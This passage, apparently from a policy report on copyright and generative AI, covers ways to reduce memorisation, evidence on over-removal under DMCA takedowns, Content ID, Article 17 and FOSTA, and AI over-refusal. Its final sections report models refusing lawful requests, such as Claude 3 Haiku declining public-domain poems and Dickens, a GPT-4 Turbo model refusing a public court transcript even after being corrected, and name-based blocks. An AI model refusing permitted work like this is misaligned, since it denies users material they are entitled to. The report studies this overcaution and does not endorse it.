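The largest model still showed a small increase in copying, probably because it had already memorised the skipped tokens during its original training. Goldfish loss therefore has to be used from the start, because it does little once a model has memorised the text. The tests also followed only one continuation from each starting point. If only one token in fifty is skipped, the weights may still contain the stretches between the gaps, and a court that asked what the model contained might not be satisfied by evidence that it reproduces the text poorly.

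### Differential privacy and near access-freeness

Both methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Differentially private training calculates how each item in the dataset would change the weights, scales down any change above a set limit, and adds random noise to the total. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

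If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. But ten copies of a chapter count as ten items, so the factor for the chapter can be as large as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee soon becomes useless for a popular book unless the training data is thoroughly deduplicated.

Even with perfect deduplication, the guarantee is weak for large datasets. Cohen proves that a user's risk of copying something is at most about e^ε × β × N, where β is the user's risk with a model that never saw the work and N is the number of copyrighted works the dataset draws on. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding speech, who might accept a one-in-ten risk, would have to keep β below about one in 300 million. Cohen guesses that a conscientious person could manage between one in a million and one in a billion, so the speech writer could just about do this. A novelist who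 wanted a one-in-a-billion risk would need a β far below that range. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

The near access-freeness standard caps a model's chance of copying a work at 2ᵏ times the chance for a safe model, meaning one trained without that work. To meet it, a developer can split the training data in two, keeping each copyrighted work entirely in one half, and train a separate model on each half. For every possible answer, the system takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. A chapter of a copyrighted novel gets a very low probability because one of the models was not trained on the novel.

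Suppose k is 20 and the safe model, which never saw the novel, would produce the chapter with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The cap is then 2⁻⁸⁰, or roughly one in a septillion, so in practice the copy will not appear in response to that prompt.

The value of k comes from the scaling, and it grows as the two models agree less. If their probabilities overlap by a quarter, the system has to multiply everything by four, so k is 2. This explains Cohen's finding that a prompt describing only a book's ideas can sometimes produce the book. If one model recognises the description and the other does not, their answers may hardly overlap, and the cap becomes too high to limit copying.

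The cap is useful only when the safe model is very unlikely to produce the passage itself. If the passage is a famous line that appears in both halves of the data, the safe model may produce it with probability 2⁻¹⁰. Multiplying by 2²⁰ then gives a cap above 1, which provides no protection. Each prompt can also leak up to k bits, so with k = 20 a book of a million bits could in principle leak in as few as 50,000 prompts.

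The guarantee has no clear legal effect either. Cohen quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's objection that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. In practice, the developer has to train two models, each on half the data, and correctly group all copies, excerpts and adaptations of each work. Cohen accepts that such methods require a lot of computation, that the resulting models may perform worse, and that both complaints also apply to differential privacy.

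### Unlearning

All these methods require action before or during training. A developer that loses a lawsuit over a finished model needs a way to remove a book from it. Retraining from scratch without the book would do this but would cost as much as the original training run.

One form of unlearning limits in advance how much retraining a removal will require. The developer splits the dataset into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a novel, the developer deletes it from the part that contains it and retrains only that part's model. But if copies and long extracts of the novel appear in most of the parts, the developer has to retrain most of the models.

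The form that takes less computing adjusts the finished weights. The software runs training in reverse on the novel to make its exact wording less probable, while continuing ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps its general abilities. The same weights also store words and grammar that the novel shares with other books, so the adjustment must be strong enough to remove all of the text but not so strong that it damages the model.

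Confirming that a text has been removed from a model is difficult. Cooper and colleagues stress that their test can show that a model has memorised a passage but never that it hasn't, because a different prompt might produce the passage. Liu and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 405B. The original model readily reproduced parts of books, while the version Meta had trained to follow instructions hardly did so until some further training brought most of the text back. Meta's training had made the model less likely to reproduce the text without removing it. Meta was not attempting unlearning, but a model that had undergone unlearning could also pass every test at release and still reproduce the text after further training.

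Nobody can easily verify that unlearning has worked at all, so a defendant trying to comply with a court order cannot assume it is perfect, as Utsunomiya and colleagues do for the sake of argument.

### Filters

Before generation, a filter can look for prompts that ask for a known book or song. During generation, it can compare the answer so far with an index of protected text and make the model choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a forbidden match. Afterwards, it can search the finished answer for such matches and withhold or shorten it if it finds any.

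Searching for exact matches is fast, even in a very large index, but easy to defeat by accident. Suppose a filter blocks any run of 50 tokens that matches a protected book. A model that has memorised the book can reproduce 49 tokens, change the next and repeat the pattern. The result is 98% identical to the original and never triggers the filter.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% if they allowed a few changed tokens. The difference gives some idea of how much an exact search misses. Some passages that the model would never reproduce exactly had a greater than 85% chance of being reproduced with only a few tokens changed. They did not test any company's filter, but an exact-match filter would let those near-copies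 through.

A filter can also block near matches, but it cannot list them all in advance, because there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. It has to calculate how many insertions, deletions and substitutions separate the answer from each candidate in the index, and someone has to choose the number below which an answer is blocked. A strict setting will also block lawful quotations.

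Counting edits does not help detect paraphrase. Take the sentence "The old ferryman counted his coins twice before he untied the rope." A model might write, "Before untying the rope, the old ferryman went over his coins a second time." The longest run of words the two sentences share is "the old ferryman". A French translation ("Le vieux passeur compta deux fois ses pièces avant de détacher la corde") shares no words with the original. Yet an unauthorised translation of a whole chapter can infringe copyright, just as a photocopy can.

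A filter could compare meanings instead of words, using software that detects similar content in sentences, even across languages. It would catch a translated chapter. But copyright does not protect ideas, and the filter would also catch plot summaries, reviews and independent accounts of the same events, many of which are lawful.

Output filters have some effect. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to them. Google's filter sometimes gave Ahmed and colleagues an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but they still recovered most of Harry Potter from Gemini. A filter will keep many ordinary users from copying text unintentionally, but it is much less reliable against someone determined to get the text.

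A filter can block a memorised passage from the output, but the passage stays in the weights. The company can switch the filter off, a customer may receive a version with a weaker one, and released weights come with no filter. The legal status of the weights therefore matters a great deal.

### What each rule would reward

An input-side rule gives developers a reason to license books or leave them out of training. The results for Phi 4 suggest that leaving them out prevents most memorisation, but models can still learn well-known passages from other sources. The seven largest models in Cooper and colleagues' book study had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that are widely quoted online. Under this rule, a developer that has paid for a licence has no further reason to limit how much its model memorises, unless the licence restricts outputs. It might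 even repeat the licensed books during training to get more value from them.

Output-side liability encourages developers to choose the cheapest way of reducing the copying that owners can see. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages if it does nothing. A filter costs $1 million and prevents 95% of the claims, for a total cost of $1.5 million including the remaining damages. Redesigning training costs $20 million and prevents 99%, for a total of $20.1 million. The developer will buy the filter. It will also remove duplicates from the training data, because that improves the model anyway, but it has no financial reason to use differential privacy or to find out what memorised material the filter is blocking.

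This result may be acceptable, because if the filter works, authors lose few sales and the public gets a better model for less money. But the developer only saves money on claims that somebody would bring, so it will put more effort into filtering out copies of famous songs, whose publishers run tests, than copies of a little-known poet's work. It will also tend to neglect translations and paraphrases, which are hard for owners to find.

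If memorisation itself were an infringement, filtering outputs would be no defence. Developers would have to change how they train models, and goldfish loss looks like the best option, since it sharply reduces recitation with little apparent harm to the model's performance. Such a rule would protect authors even after the weights had left the developer's control. But a developer that measured memorisation would be creating evidence against itself, so some companies would choose not to test for it unless the law required testing or gave credit for it.

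A strict version would also punish developers for memorisation they cannot entirely prevent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might shield models from being declared unlawful copies, but be less willing to protect a developer whose choices, such as deliberately repeating particular books in the training data, made memorisation much more likely. Liability would then depend on fault. A court could ask whether the developer had removed duplicates and used a training method known to reduce copying, much as it might ask whether a factory had fitted the usual safety guards.

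The effect of a rule on memorisation would depend on the measure a court adopted. If the court counted all text to which the model assigned a higher probability than comparable new prose, Llama 3.1 70B would contain 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. If it counted only text that someone could obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts, the figure would be 12.3%. Under the second measure, a developer could lawfully leave more than half the novel in the weights, as long as that text stayed too improbable for anyone to extract. Better extraction techniques could then make the model unlawful without any change to its weights.

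## What earlier intermediary liability rules did to lawful content

A filter strict enough to catch near-copies also blocks some lawful quotations, so liability for outputs could keep lawful material from the public. Web hosts, search engines and video sites have faced a similar trade-off since the 1990s, and researchers have checked many of their decisions. Most of the evidence concerns notice and takedown in US copyright law, YouTube's Content ID system, Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and section 230, which gives US platforms immunity from liability for user content.

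### Notice and takedown

Before Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, copyright owners wanted internet services to be liable for users' posts, as a publisher is for its books. The services replied that nobody could check millions of posts the way an editor checks a magazine. As a compromise, section 512 of the Act created the safe harbour for hosts that promptly take down infringing uploads after notice. A host must also have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The user remains liable.

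An owner's notice has to identify the work, give the copy's location, and include a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The host takes the copy down and tells the uploader, who can reply with a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner and, unless the owner sues, restores the material 10 to 14 business days later. A lawful video can therefore be offline for two weeks or more even if the uploader objects at once and the owner never answers. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this delay in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its advertisements just before the election. Search engines do not have to tell a website that they have removed a link to it.

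The Act also penalises false notices, but weakly. Under section 512(f), someone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright must pay for the resulting losses, and the victim has to prove both the knowledge and the losses. In *Lenz v. Universal* (2016), an appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but it accepted a sincere belief that the material infringed, even if that belief was unreasonable.

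Suppose a host earns $1 from a post and would owe the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 if it kept the post and lost in court. Keeping the post makes financial sense only if the chance of losing is below one in 150,000. A host that removes lawful material risks almost nothing, because its terms of service usually protect it from claims by its users.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) gives the most detailed account of how services behave under these incentives. The researchers confidentially questioned nearly three dozen services and notice senders. Most services said they took material down when they were unsure. Four removed everything a notice named. Another, which had a board to review hard cases, described each refusal as "betting the company". Only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Services with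 few notices and loyal users were more willing to push back, and at most services a person still read the notices.

The team then examined 108.3 million removal requests from May to October 2013, held by Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the notices they receive. Of these requests, 99.8% asked Google to remove links from its web search. For a random sample of 1,826, researchers compared the work named in the request with the page it targeted. In 4.2% of cases the two plainly did not match. A request about the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one about the television series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108.3 million requests would have been mistaken.

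In all, 28.4% of the sample raised some doubt about validity, which is not an error rate, although people often quote it as one. The largest group of doubtful requests, 10.6% of the sample, made the targeted copy hard to find, usually by linking to a page of search results, and many of those copies may well have been pirated. Another 7.3% of requests raised a possible fair use defence, which might have failed in court. But the team probably missed some errors, because it assumed that a request was valid if the page had since disappeared, as about a quarter had.

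A doubtful request does no harm if the service refuses it. Urban and colleagues note that Google reported granting 97.5% of requests overall. If that rate applied to these requests, then even if every refused request was doubtful, about 26% of all requests were doubtful but granted (28.4% doubtful minus 2.5% refused).

Requests about Google's image search were worse. The team had doubts about 70.2% of a separate sample of 1,732 requests, or 36.8% after excluding one person who had sent more than half of them, all apparently invalid. The image search requests mostly targeted blogs, personal websites and social media, where a mistake is more likely to hide someone's own writing or pictures than on the file-sharing sites that most web search requests targeted.

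Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticizes the research because Google helped pay for it. The researchers disclosed the funding and said that no funder had seen the results before publication. The paper's stronger objection is that nearly all the notices went to Google, which receives unusually many and processes them largely by machine. The percentages are weak evidence about small hosts where someone reads each notice.

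Other studies suggest that notices are mostly accurate when copyright owners use them to report infringement, but are easy to abuse. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) summarises more than a dozen studies. In one, Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined 9,890 requests to remove Israeli web pages from Google's results. Two-thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from a single sender trying to hide damaging material. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringements and 5% targeted uses that were probably lawful.

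Two small experiments from the early 2000s tested how hosts respond to false copyright complaints. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century political essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained about it under another name. Seven took it down. Researchers at Oxford did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, using one British provider and one American. The British provider removed the passage without question, but the American one first asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury. Two providers prove little, but the result suggests that even modest formalities can deter a bogus complaint.

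The volume of requests has since grown greatly. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search handled more than five billion in 2025 and removed about 54% of the links. Another 35% were not yet in its index, so it blocked them in advance, and 8% were duplicates. It took no action on 3%, including links to Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and government sites. Google tends to catch such errors when the targeted site is well known, but it may miss them when the site is small.

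All these figures predate the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox*, which narrowed contributory liability and may have made American hosts more willing to refuse weak notices.

### Content ID

In 2007, the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion, and YouTube launched Content ID the same year. The system goes well beyond what section 512 requires. Owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and software compares a digital fingerprint of every new upload with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience, or leaves it up and gives the owner the advertising revenue, depending on what the owner chose in advance.

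YouTube processed about 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, up 14% from 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. In over 90% of cases, copyright owners took the video's revenue instead of blocking it. Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won about 67% of those disputes. They also won 75% of the appeals they brought after losing. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the owner must sue to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

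The low dispute rate, YouTube's best evidence that the system works, measures how often people object, which depends on much more than how often the software is wrong. Many uploaders earn nothing from their videos, so they lose nothing when someone else collects the advertising money. Others may not know that a recording is out of copyright or that their use is fair. The owner who made the claim also decides the dispute and the first appeal because, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the company cannot determine who owns what. An owner can respond to a dispute by demanding formal removal of the video, which may put a "strike" on the uploader's account, and YouTube closes accounts with enough strikes. The digital rights group EFF argues that users feel pressured not to object.

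People are also reluctant to contest removals elsewhere. In a 2019 survey by Jon Penney, described by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, only 34% of 1,296 respondents said they would challenge a takedown they believed was wrong. Women were less willing than men.

YouTube uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims, but the share of claims that were wrong cannot be determined from YouTube's data. The published figures would be the same if 10% of claims, about 250 million, were wrong and 3.5% of the affected uploaders disputed and won, or if 1% were wrong and about a third did.

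YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a disputed claim expires if the owner does not respond within 30 days, and the 67% success rate includes these cases as wins for the uploader. Some owners probably let valid claims lapse because they were not worth the trouble, so the rate does not mean that two-thirds of disputed claims were mistaken.

To measure errors without relying on disputes, researchers have to upload videos whose legal status they already know. In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026, preliminary draft), Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues privately uploaded a large number of blank-screen videos with music on the soundtrack. Of these, 790 used recordings of out-of-copyright classical works, released under licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. None of the 790 should have received a claim, but 359 (45.4%)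 did.

YouTube's matching software rarely mistook one piece of music for another. When it flagged a modern commercial recording, it named the right work 97.9% of the time, and it usually recognised the classical compositions too. But every claim on a classical video pointed to the wrong recording. The software might, for example, match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to somebody else's from 2010. YouTube also never asks owners when their copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the copyright has ended. Most of the errors came from what owners had put in the database, so better matching software would not remove them.

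Classical music is an unusually hard case, so the 45.4% is not an estimate for YouTube as a whole. Suppose 1,000 music uploads include 950 that use protected recordings and 50 that use free ones like those in the test. At the rates Arnórsson and colleagues found, the system would flag about 519 of the first group and 23 of the second. Only about 4% of its flags would be wrong, which a copyright owner or a regulator might reasonably call accurate, but a pianist who uploads a freely licensed Bach recording would still face about a 45% chance of a false claim.

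### Article 17

Until 2019, EU platforms were generally not directly liable for users' infringing uploads unless they had actively contributed (Brieske and Peukert, *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*). Article 17 of that year's copyright directive reversed this for services that make money by organising and promoting large amounts of user-uploaded material. These services became directly liable for their users' uploads and lost the safe harbour for hosts (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Article 17 survives but freedom of expression safeguards are key*, 2022).

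A service can still escape liability if it meets three conditions. It must make best efforts to obtain a licence. It must make best efforts, by the standards of its industry, to keep out specific works that owners have told it about. It must also remove infringing material quickly after a notice and make best efforts to stop anyone uploading it again. What counts as best efforts depends on the service's size, its audience and the cost of the available technology. New, small services have lighter duties.

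Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the second condition and the duty to stop repeat uploads. It argued that a large platform could meet them only by filtering everything before publication, and that filters cannot recognise a parody or a fair quotation. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court accepted that the rules effectively require such filtering and restrict freedom of expression, but upheld them because the directive also protects users.

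The most important protection is that services must keep lawful works available, while they only have to try to block infringing ones. The Court said that a filter that could not adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads would break the law. Owners must first supply the relevant information about their works, and a service need not block material if it would have to make its own legal assessment to know that the material infringes. Users must also have a quick complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision.

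These principles are difficult to put into practice, since a fingerprint can show that a video contains a song but not whether the video is a parody. Germany's law partly addresses this by presuming that certain short extracts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of film or music or 160 characters of text, provided the user takes less than half of the work and combines it with other material. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but software can apply them. The platform normally has to leave such an upload online until it has dealt with the owner's complaint.

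It is unclear how much lawful material platforms have removed because of Article 17, since the largest platform had already been filtering uploads for more than a decade. A French government survey from 2020, before member states had to apply the article, shows that wrongful blocking was already happening. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that 33% of French internet users had shared other people's audio or video. Of those, 13% had had an upload blocked, 58% of the blocked users had challenged the latest decision, and 56% of the challenges had succeeded. Multiplied together, these percentages imply that 1.4% of French internet users, or more than 700,000 people, had successfully challenged a block. This excludes people who were wrongly blocked and did not complain.

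Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, a reassessment from June 2024, argues that most of the harm opponents predicted never happened. It puts the rate of wrongful blocking at 0.005% and calls the problem "extremely marginal". This is a fair judgment of the opponents' warnings, since parody and criticism did not vanish from YouTube in Europe. But the 0.005% is a minimum, because it is based on YouTube's figures for disputes. The article also reports that uploaders challenge automated claims about half as often as manual ones, perhaps because software makes fewer mistakes than people, or because people object less to a routine notice from a machine.

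Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *Mandate to overblock*, looked for the effects in Germany and France by studying what happened to YouTube's videos and the diversity of its content. The team's *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*, published by Wolters Kluwer, reports results suggesting that YouTube's published figures may understate how much copyright moderation takes place. YouTube reported about 946,000 intellectual property decisions to the EU's public database in the 30 days to 27 July 2024. In an average month that year, it processed more than 180 million Content ID claims worldwide. The two totals cover different territories and different kinds of action, so the gap does not prove that YouTube was hiding anything, but it shows how little of the system outsiders can examine.

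### Section 230 and FOSTA

For most harms other than copyright infringement, American law has taken almost the opposite approach. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. A person defamed in a forum can sue the author but not the forum, even if the forum knew about the post and left it up. The immunity does not extend to intellectual property claims or federal crimes. Section 230 also protects a service that chooses to remove material, so it puts little pressure on services either to remove posts or to keep them.

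Congress made an exception in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA. The Act created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or up to 25 if the operator recklessly disregarded sex trafficking. It also opened websites to state prosecutions and to lawsuits by victims.

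Services reacted before the law took effect. Craigslist closed its whole US personals section two days after the Senate passed the bill, although most people had used it to look for dates or friends. Reddit banned several forums about escorts that week. No prosecutor had told either company to do so. Checking every personal ad for signs of prostitution would have been expensive and unreliable, and the section was worth little to Craigslist compared with the risk.

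Federal prosecutors brought only one case in three years under the crime FOSTA created, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The magazine Filter identifies the case as the June 2020 indictment of the operator of CityXGuide.com. Victims had won no damages under FOSTA either. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new and that older laws had worked well for them. They had seized Backpage, the main target of the campaign for FOSTA, a few days before the president signed the law.

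FOSTA may still have deterred some websites that did promote trafficking, which the number of prosecutions would not show. But many who ran such sites moved them overseas, which made evidence harder to collect. GAO could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure because they happened within days of each other. The closures at Craigslist and Reddit are easier to attribute to FOSTA, since neither involved Backpage.

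### Infringing copies that stay up

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society acknowledges that academics and campaigners with a particular interest in free expression conducted many of the studies of over-removal. It says it would welcome more data from copyright owners and victims of defamation, because services also leave up material that the law requires them to remove.

Copyright owners have a strong case, because Section 512 deals with one copy at a time. An owner who has a film removed from one address may find it at another the same afternoon. In Google's figures for 2025, the 35% of links that were not yet in its index came to more than 1.7 billion, and many belonged to mirror sites that pirates had set up to replace blocked ones. The owners whom Urban and colleagues interviewed were most frustrated by foreign sites that ignore notices.

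Even the best filters miss many infringing uploads. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised clips, uploaded between July 2024 and May 2025, that drew more than 250 million views in total. More than 200,000 people watched Disney's remake of *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube within days of its release. YouTube replied that its Content ID system had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the previous year, but this does not explain how the system missed a new film from a major studio.

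Independent musicians do worse than the studios. Arnórsson and colleagues also uploaded clips of 4,000 protected recordings, and Content ID missed 45.4% of them, coincidentally the same percentage as its false claims on classical music. It caught about 90% of recordings from the three major labels and their subsidiaries but only about half of the rest. YouTube gives only 7,626 owners direct access to Content ID, and others have to go through a paid intermediary or search for copies themselves. Some may have decided that enforcement was not worth it, so not every missed recording is a failure of the system.

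Content ID therefore claimed some lawful uploads and missed some infringing ones. Both errors can come from the database, which may lack an independent singer's songs or contain a false entry that matches a pianist's Bach recording. An accurate database that more owners could join would help both musicians, whereas a stricter or looser matching setting would not.

### What made services remove too much

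The size and uncertainty of the penalty seem to have mattered more than whether liability was strict. Article 17 makes services directly liable, and strictly liable unless they meet the three conditions, yet European users noticed little change on YouTube. FOSTA required intent or recklessness, but lawful forums closed almost immediately after it passed because the penalties included prison and it was unclear how courts would read "facilitate". The hosts that Urban and colleagues interviewed had a safe harbour and still removed lawful material because they were afraid of losing that protection. Commercial value also matters, since YouTube's business depends on its users' videos, while Craigslist could operate without personals.

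Short deadlines should have a similar effect, but the evidence is thinner. Germany's 2017 social network law, NetzDG, gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and allowed fines of up to €50 million. Techdirt's *Lessons From Making Internet Companies Liable For User's Speech* (2018) quotes Daphne Keller, who spent years on removals at Google, predicting that such laws would make over-removal more common. The reasoning is convincing because a service with a day to decide cannot investigate much, but her prediction does not establish that over-removal increased.

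There is much better evidence that complaints invite abuse when they are free and easy to file. In both the image search study and the Israeli one, a single sender accounted for most of the invalid requests. YouTube judged that more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form in 2025 probably involved a false claim of ownership, and it found attempted abuse there more than ten times as often as in its other tools. Restricting access to complaint tools reduces abuse, but it keeps out the small copyright owners whose work the filters miss. A financial penalty for false claims would be fairer to them, provided courts actually imposed it.

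Without a usable appeal, mistaken removals become permanent. On YouTube, uploaders appealed 9.9% of web form removals in 2025, nearly 20 times the dispute rate for Content ID claims. This is likely partly because removal takes away the whole video, while most Content ID claims take only its revenue. People evidently object when enough is at stake and the form is easy to find. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a stronger remedy in an experiment summarised by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Creators paid a deposit to bring a challenge before an independent body, and the platform had to reimburse them if they won. Wrongful removals therefore cost the platform money, and the number of correct decisions rose significantly.

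### Hosting a file and composing an answer

These regimes all concern material that somebody else made, whereas a generative model generates its own output. Mistakenly blocking a chatbot's lawful answer typically does less harm, probably, than blocking a parody on YouTube, because no existing work is lost, no creator loses an audience, and the user can rephrase the question or try another chatbot. The mistake is also less likely to be discovered. Counter-notices rely on an uploader who knows what the video contained and wants it back, but a user who gets a vague answer may never learn that a filter was responsible.

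Because a chatbot composes its answers, an AI company also has more choices than a host. A host that receives a valid notice about a ten-second clip in an hour-long lecture will usually take down the whole lecture. A chatbot can omit or paraphrase the protected passage and still give the rest of the answer. Liability might therefore lead to blander answers more often than to missing ones. Someone who wants to know what happens in a novel would lose very little, but a critic who needs the exact words would not get them.

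Complaints would also work differently because a chatbot has no single file to delete. Complying with a notice would mean suppressing the passage in all future answers, including reviews and lawful quotations. Article 17's duty to stop repeat uploads is a closer precedent for this than section 512. The Court of Justice requires a filter to adequately separate lawful from unlawful uses, which would be even harder for a chatbot company than for a video platform that can see the finished parody. The chatbot company sees only a request for four lines of a song and has to guess what the user will do with them.

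Immunity is also harder to justify for a company whose system wrote the words. Under Section 230, the original author of a defamatory post can still be held liable, but a chatbot's answer may have no author besides the company's system, and it is disputed whether the section covers generated text at all. Content ID's most successful compromise would also be hard to apply to chatbots. It keeps over 90% of claimed videos online by paying the copyright owner from the advertising around each video, but a chatbot's answer may draw on thousands of works and often carries no advertising.

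Over-removal by a chatbot is harder to measure. Urban and colleagues could compare each removal request with the page it targeted because Lumen had kept the requests and most of the pages still existed. No public archive holds the chatbot answers that filters cut off. To estimate how many were lawful, researchers would have to send the same prompts to a model with its filter on and off, and few outsiders can switch the filter off.

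## When AI developers block or exclude lawful material

A chatbot company deciding whether to release an answer faces much the same choice as a host with an upload that may infringe copyright, except that a single answer earns the company almost nothing. Let p be the chance that the answer infringes copyright, q the chance that an infringing answer leads to a successful lawsuit, L the damages, and v the answer's value to the company. Releasing the answer costs p × q × L on average, so the company does better to refuse whenever this exceeds v.

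Suppose v is one cent, q is 1 in 1,000 and L is $150,000, the US statutory maximum for one work. An infringing answer then costs the company $150 on average (0.001 × $150,000). The company should therefore refuse whenever p is above 1 in 15,000, which means refusing even an answer that is 99.99% certain to be lawful.

Companies don't calculate this for every answer, and the formula is incomplete. Courts award the maximum only for wilful infringement, and only once per work. Legal fees and bad publicity make a mistake more expensive, while a company that can paraphrase a passage doesn't have to either copy it or refuse. The figures are only illustrative, but the imbalance is real. The company pays in full for its mistakes but earns a cent from a good answer, even one that saves the user an afternoon's work.

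### Why a poor filter pays

Infringing answers are rare, so most of what even a good filter blocks will be lawful. Suppose 100 out of a million answers infringe. A filter that catches 99% of the infringing answers and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones will block 99 infringing answers and 9,999 lawful ones, so about 99% of the answers it blocks will be lawful.

The company would still want this filter. On the figures above, the 99 infringing answers it blocks would have cost the company $14,850 in expected damages, while the 9,999 lawful ones it blocks would have earned about $100. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would spare users some 9,000 wrongful refusals but earn the company only $90 more per million answers. The company therefore has a strong financial incentive to catch more infringement but little to refuse fewer lawful requests.

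### Poems, cartoon characters and names

Some of the clearest evidence of wrongful blocking concerns works whose copyright has expired, because copyright gives the company no reason to refuse. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for 100 famous English poems and 100 old bestsellers, all out of copyright in most countries. Each request either named the work or supplied its first 50 words. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the requests for poems and 75% of those for books. In one example, Claude 3 declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, saying it was copyrighted, although Dickens published it in 1859.

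OpenAI's GPT-4o refused no more than 2% of these requests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made errors with both groups, refusing 17% of the requests for the old bestsellers but none of the ordinary requests for 50 books still in copyright. GPT-4o refused 80% of direct requests for 20 books that are free of copyright in some countries and protected in others. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

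Reports about quotations and documents are mostly anecdotal. In *Refusal to work with "Copyrighted Material" in 4-Turbo (0125-preview)?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum describes giving a model the public transcript of a court hearing and asking how many employees a company had. The model refused four times on copyright grounds, even after the user explained that copyright did not apply.

Image and video tools have blocked whole characters. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in autumn 2025, users immediately filled it with videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that about a week later the app was blocking Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula, with a warning about "similarity to third-party content". All three are in the public domain in the US, but Disney's later versions of Mickey Mouse and Pooh are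 still protected, and a filter that works by name cannot identify which version a user wants. Film studios thought the new limits were too weak. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* reports that within days the Motion Picture Association demanded "immediate and decisive action".

Google's treatment of Disney characters shows how much blocking depends on q, the chance of a lawsuit. Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* found that Gemini still drew Disney characters later that month but afterwards refused all requests for them, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". Gemini still drew Shrek, who belongs to other companies. Copyright protects Shrek just as well, but it was Disney that had sent the letter. Blocking every Disney character also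 stops parodies, some of which would be fair use.

Blocks on names are cruder still, because they stop true statements as well as false ones and affect everyone who shares the name. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message if a prompt contained the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same result for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. TechSpot traces the behaviour to false statements about real people. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had said that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. OpenAI responded with a hard-coded filter on his name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, who neither threatened to sue nor heard from the company. There was no obvious reason to block Zittrain.

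The blocks on Hood and on Disney's characters are the best evidence that legal threats lead to over-blocking, since each followed a specific complaint. Broader tests of refusals cover many more topics, but the causes of their results are harder to identify.

### How often models refuse lawful requests

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,121 Wikipedia pages and told them to repeat the text. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek's chatbot fell in between. Some refusals mentioned copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reproduce its text with attribution. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because the allegations "could be defamatory".

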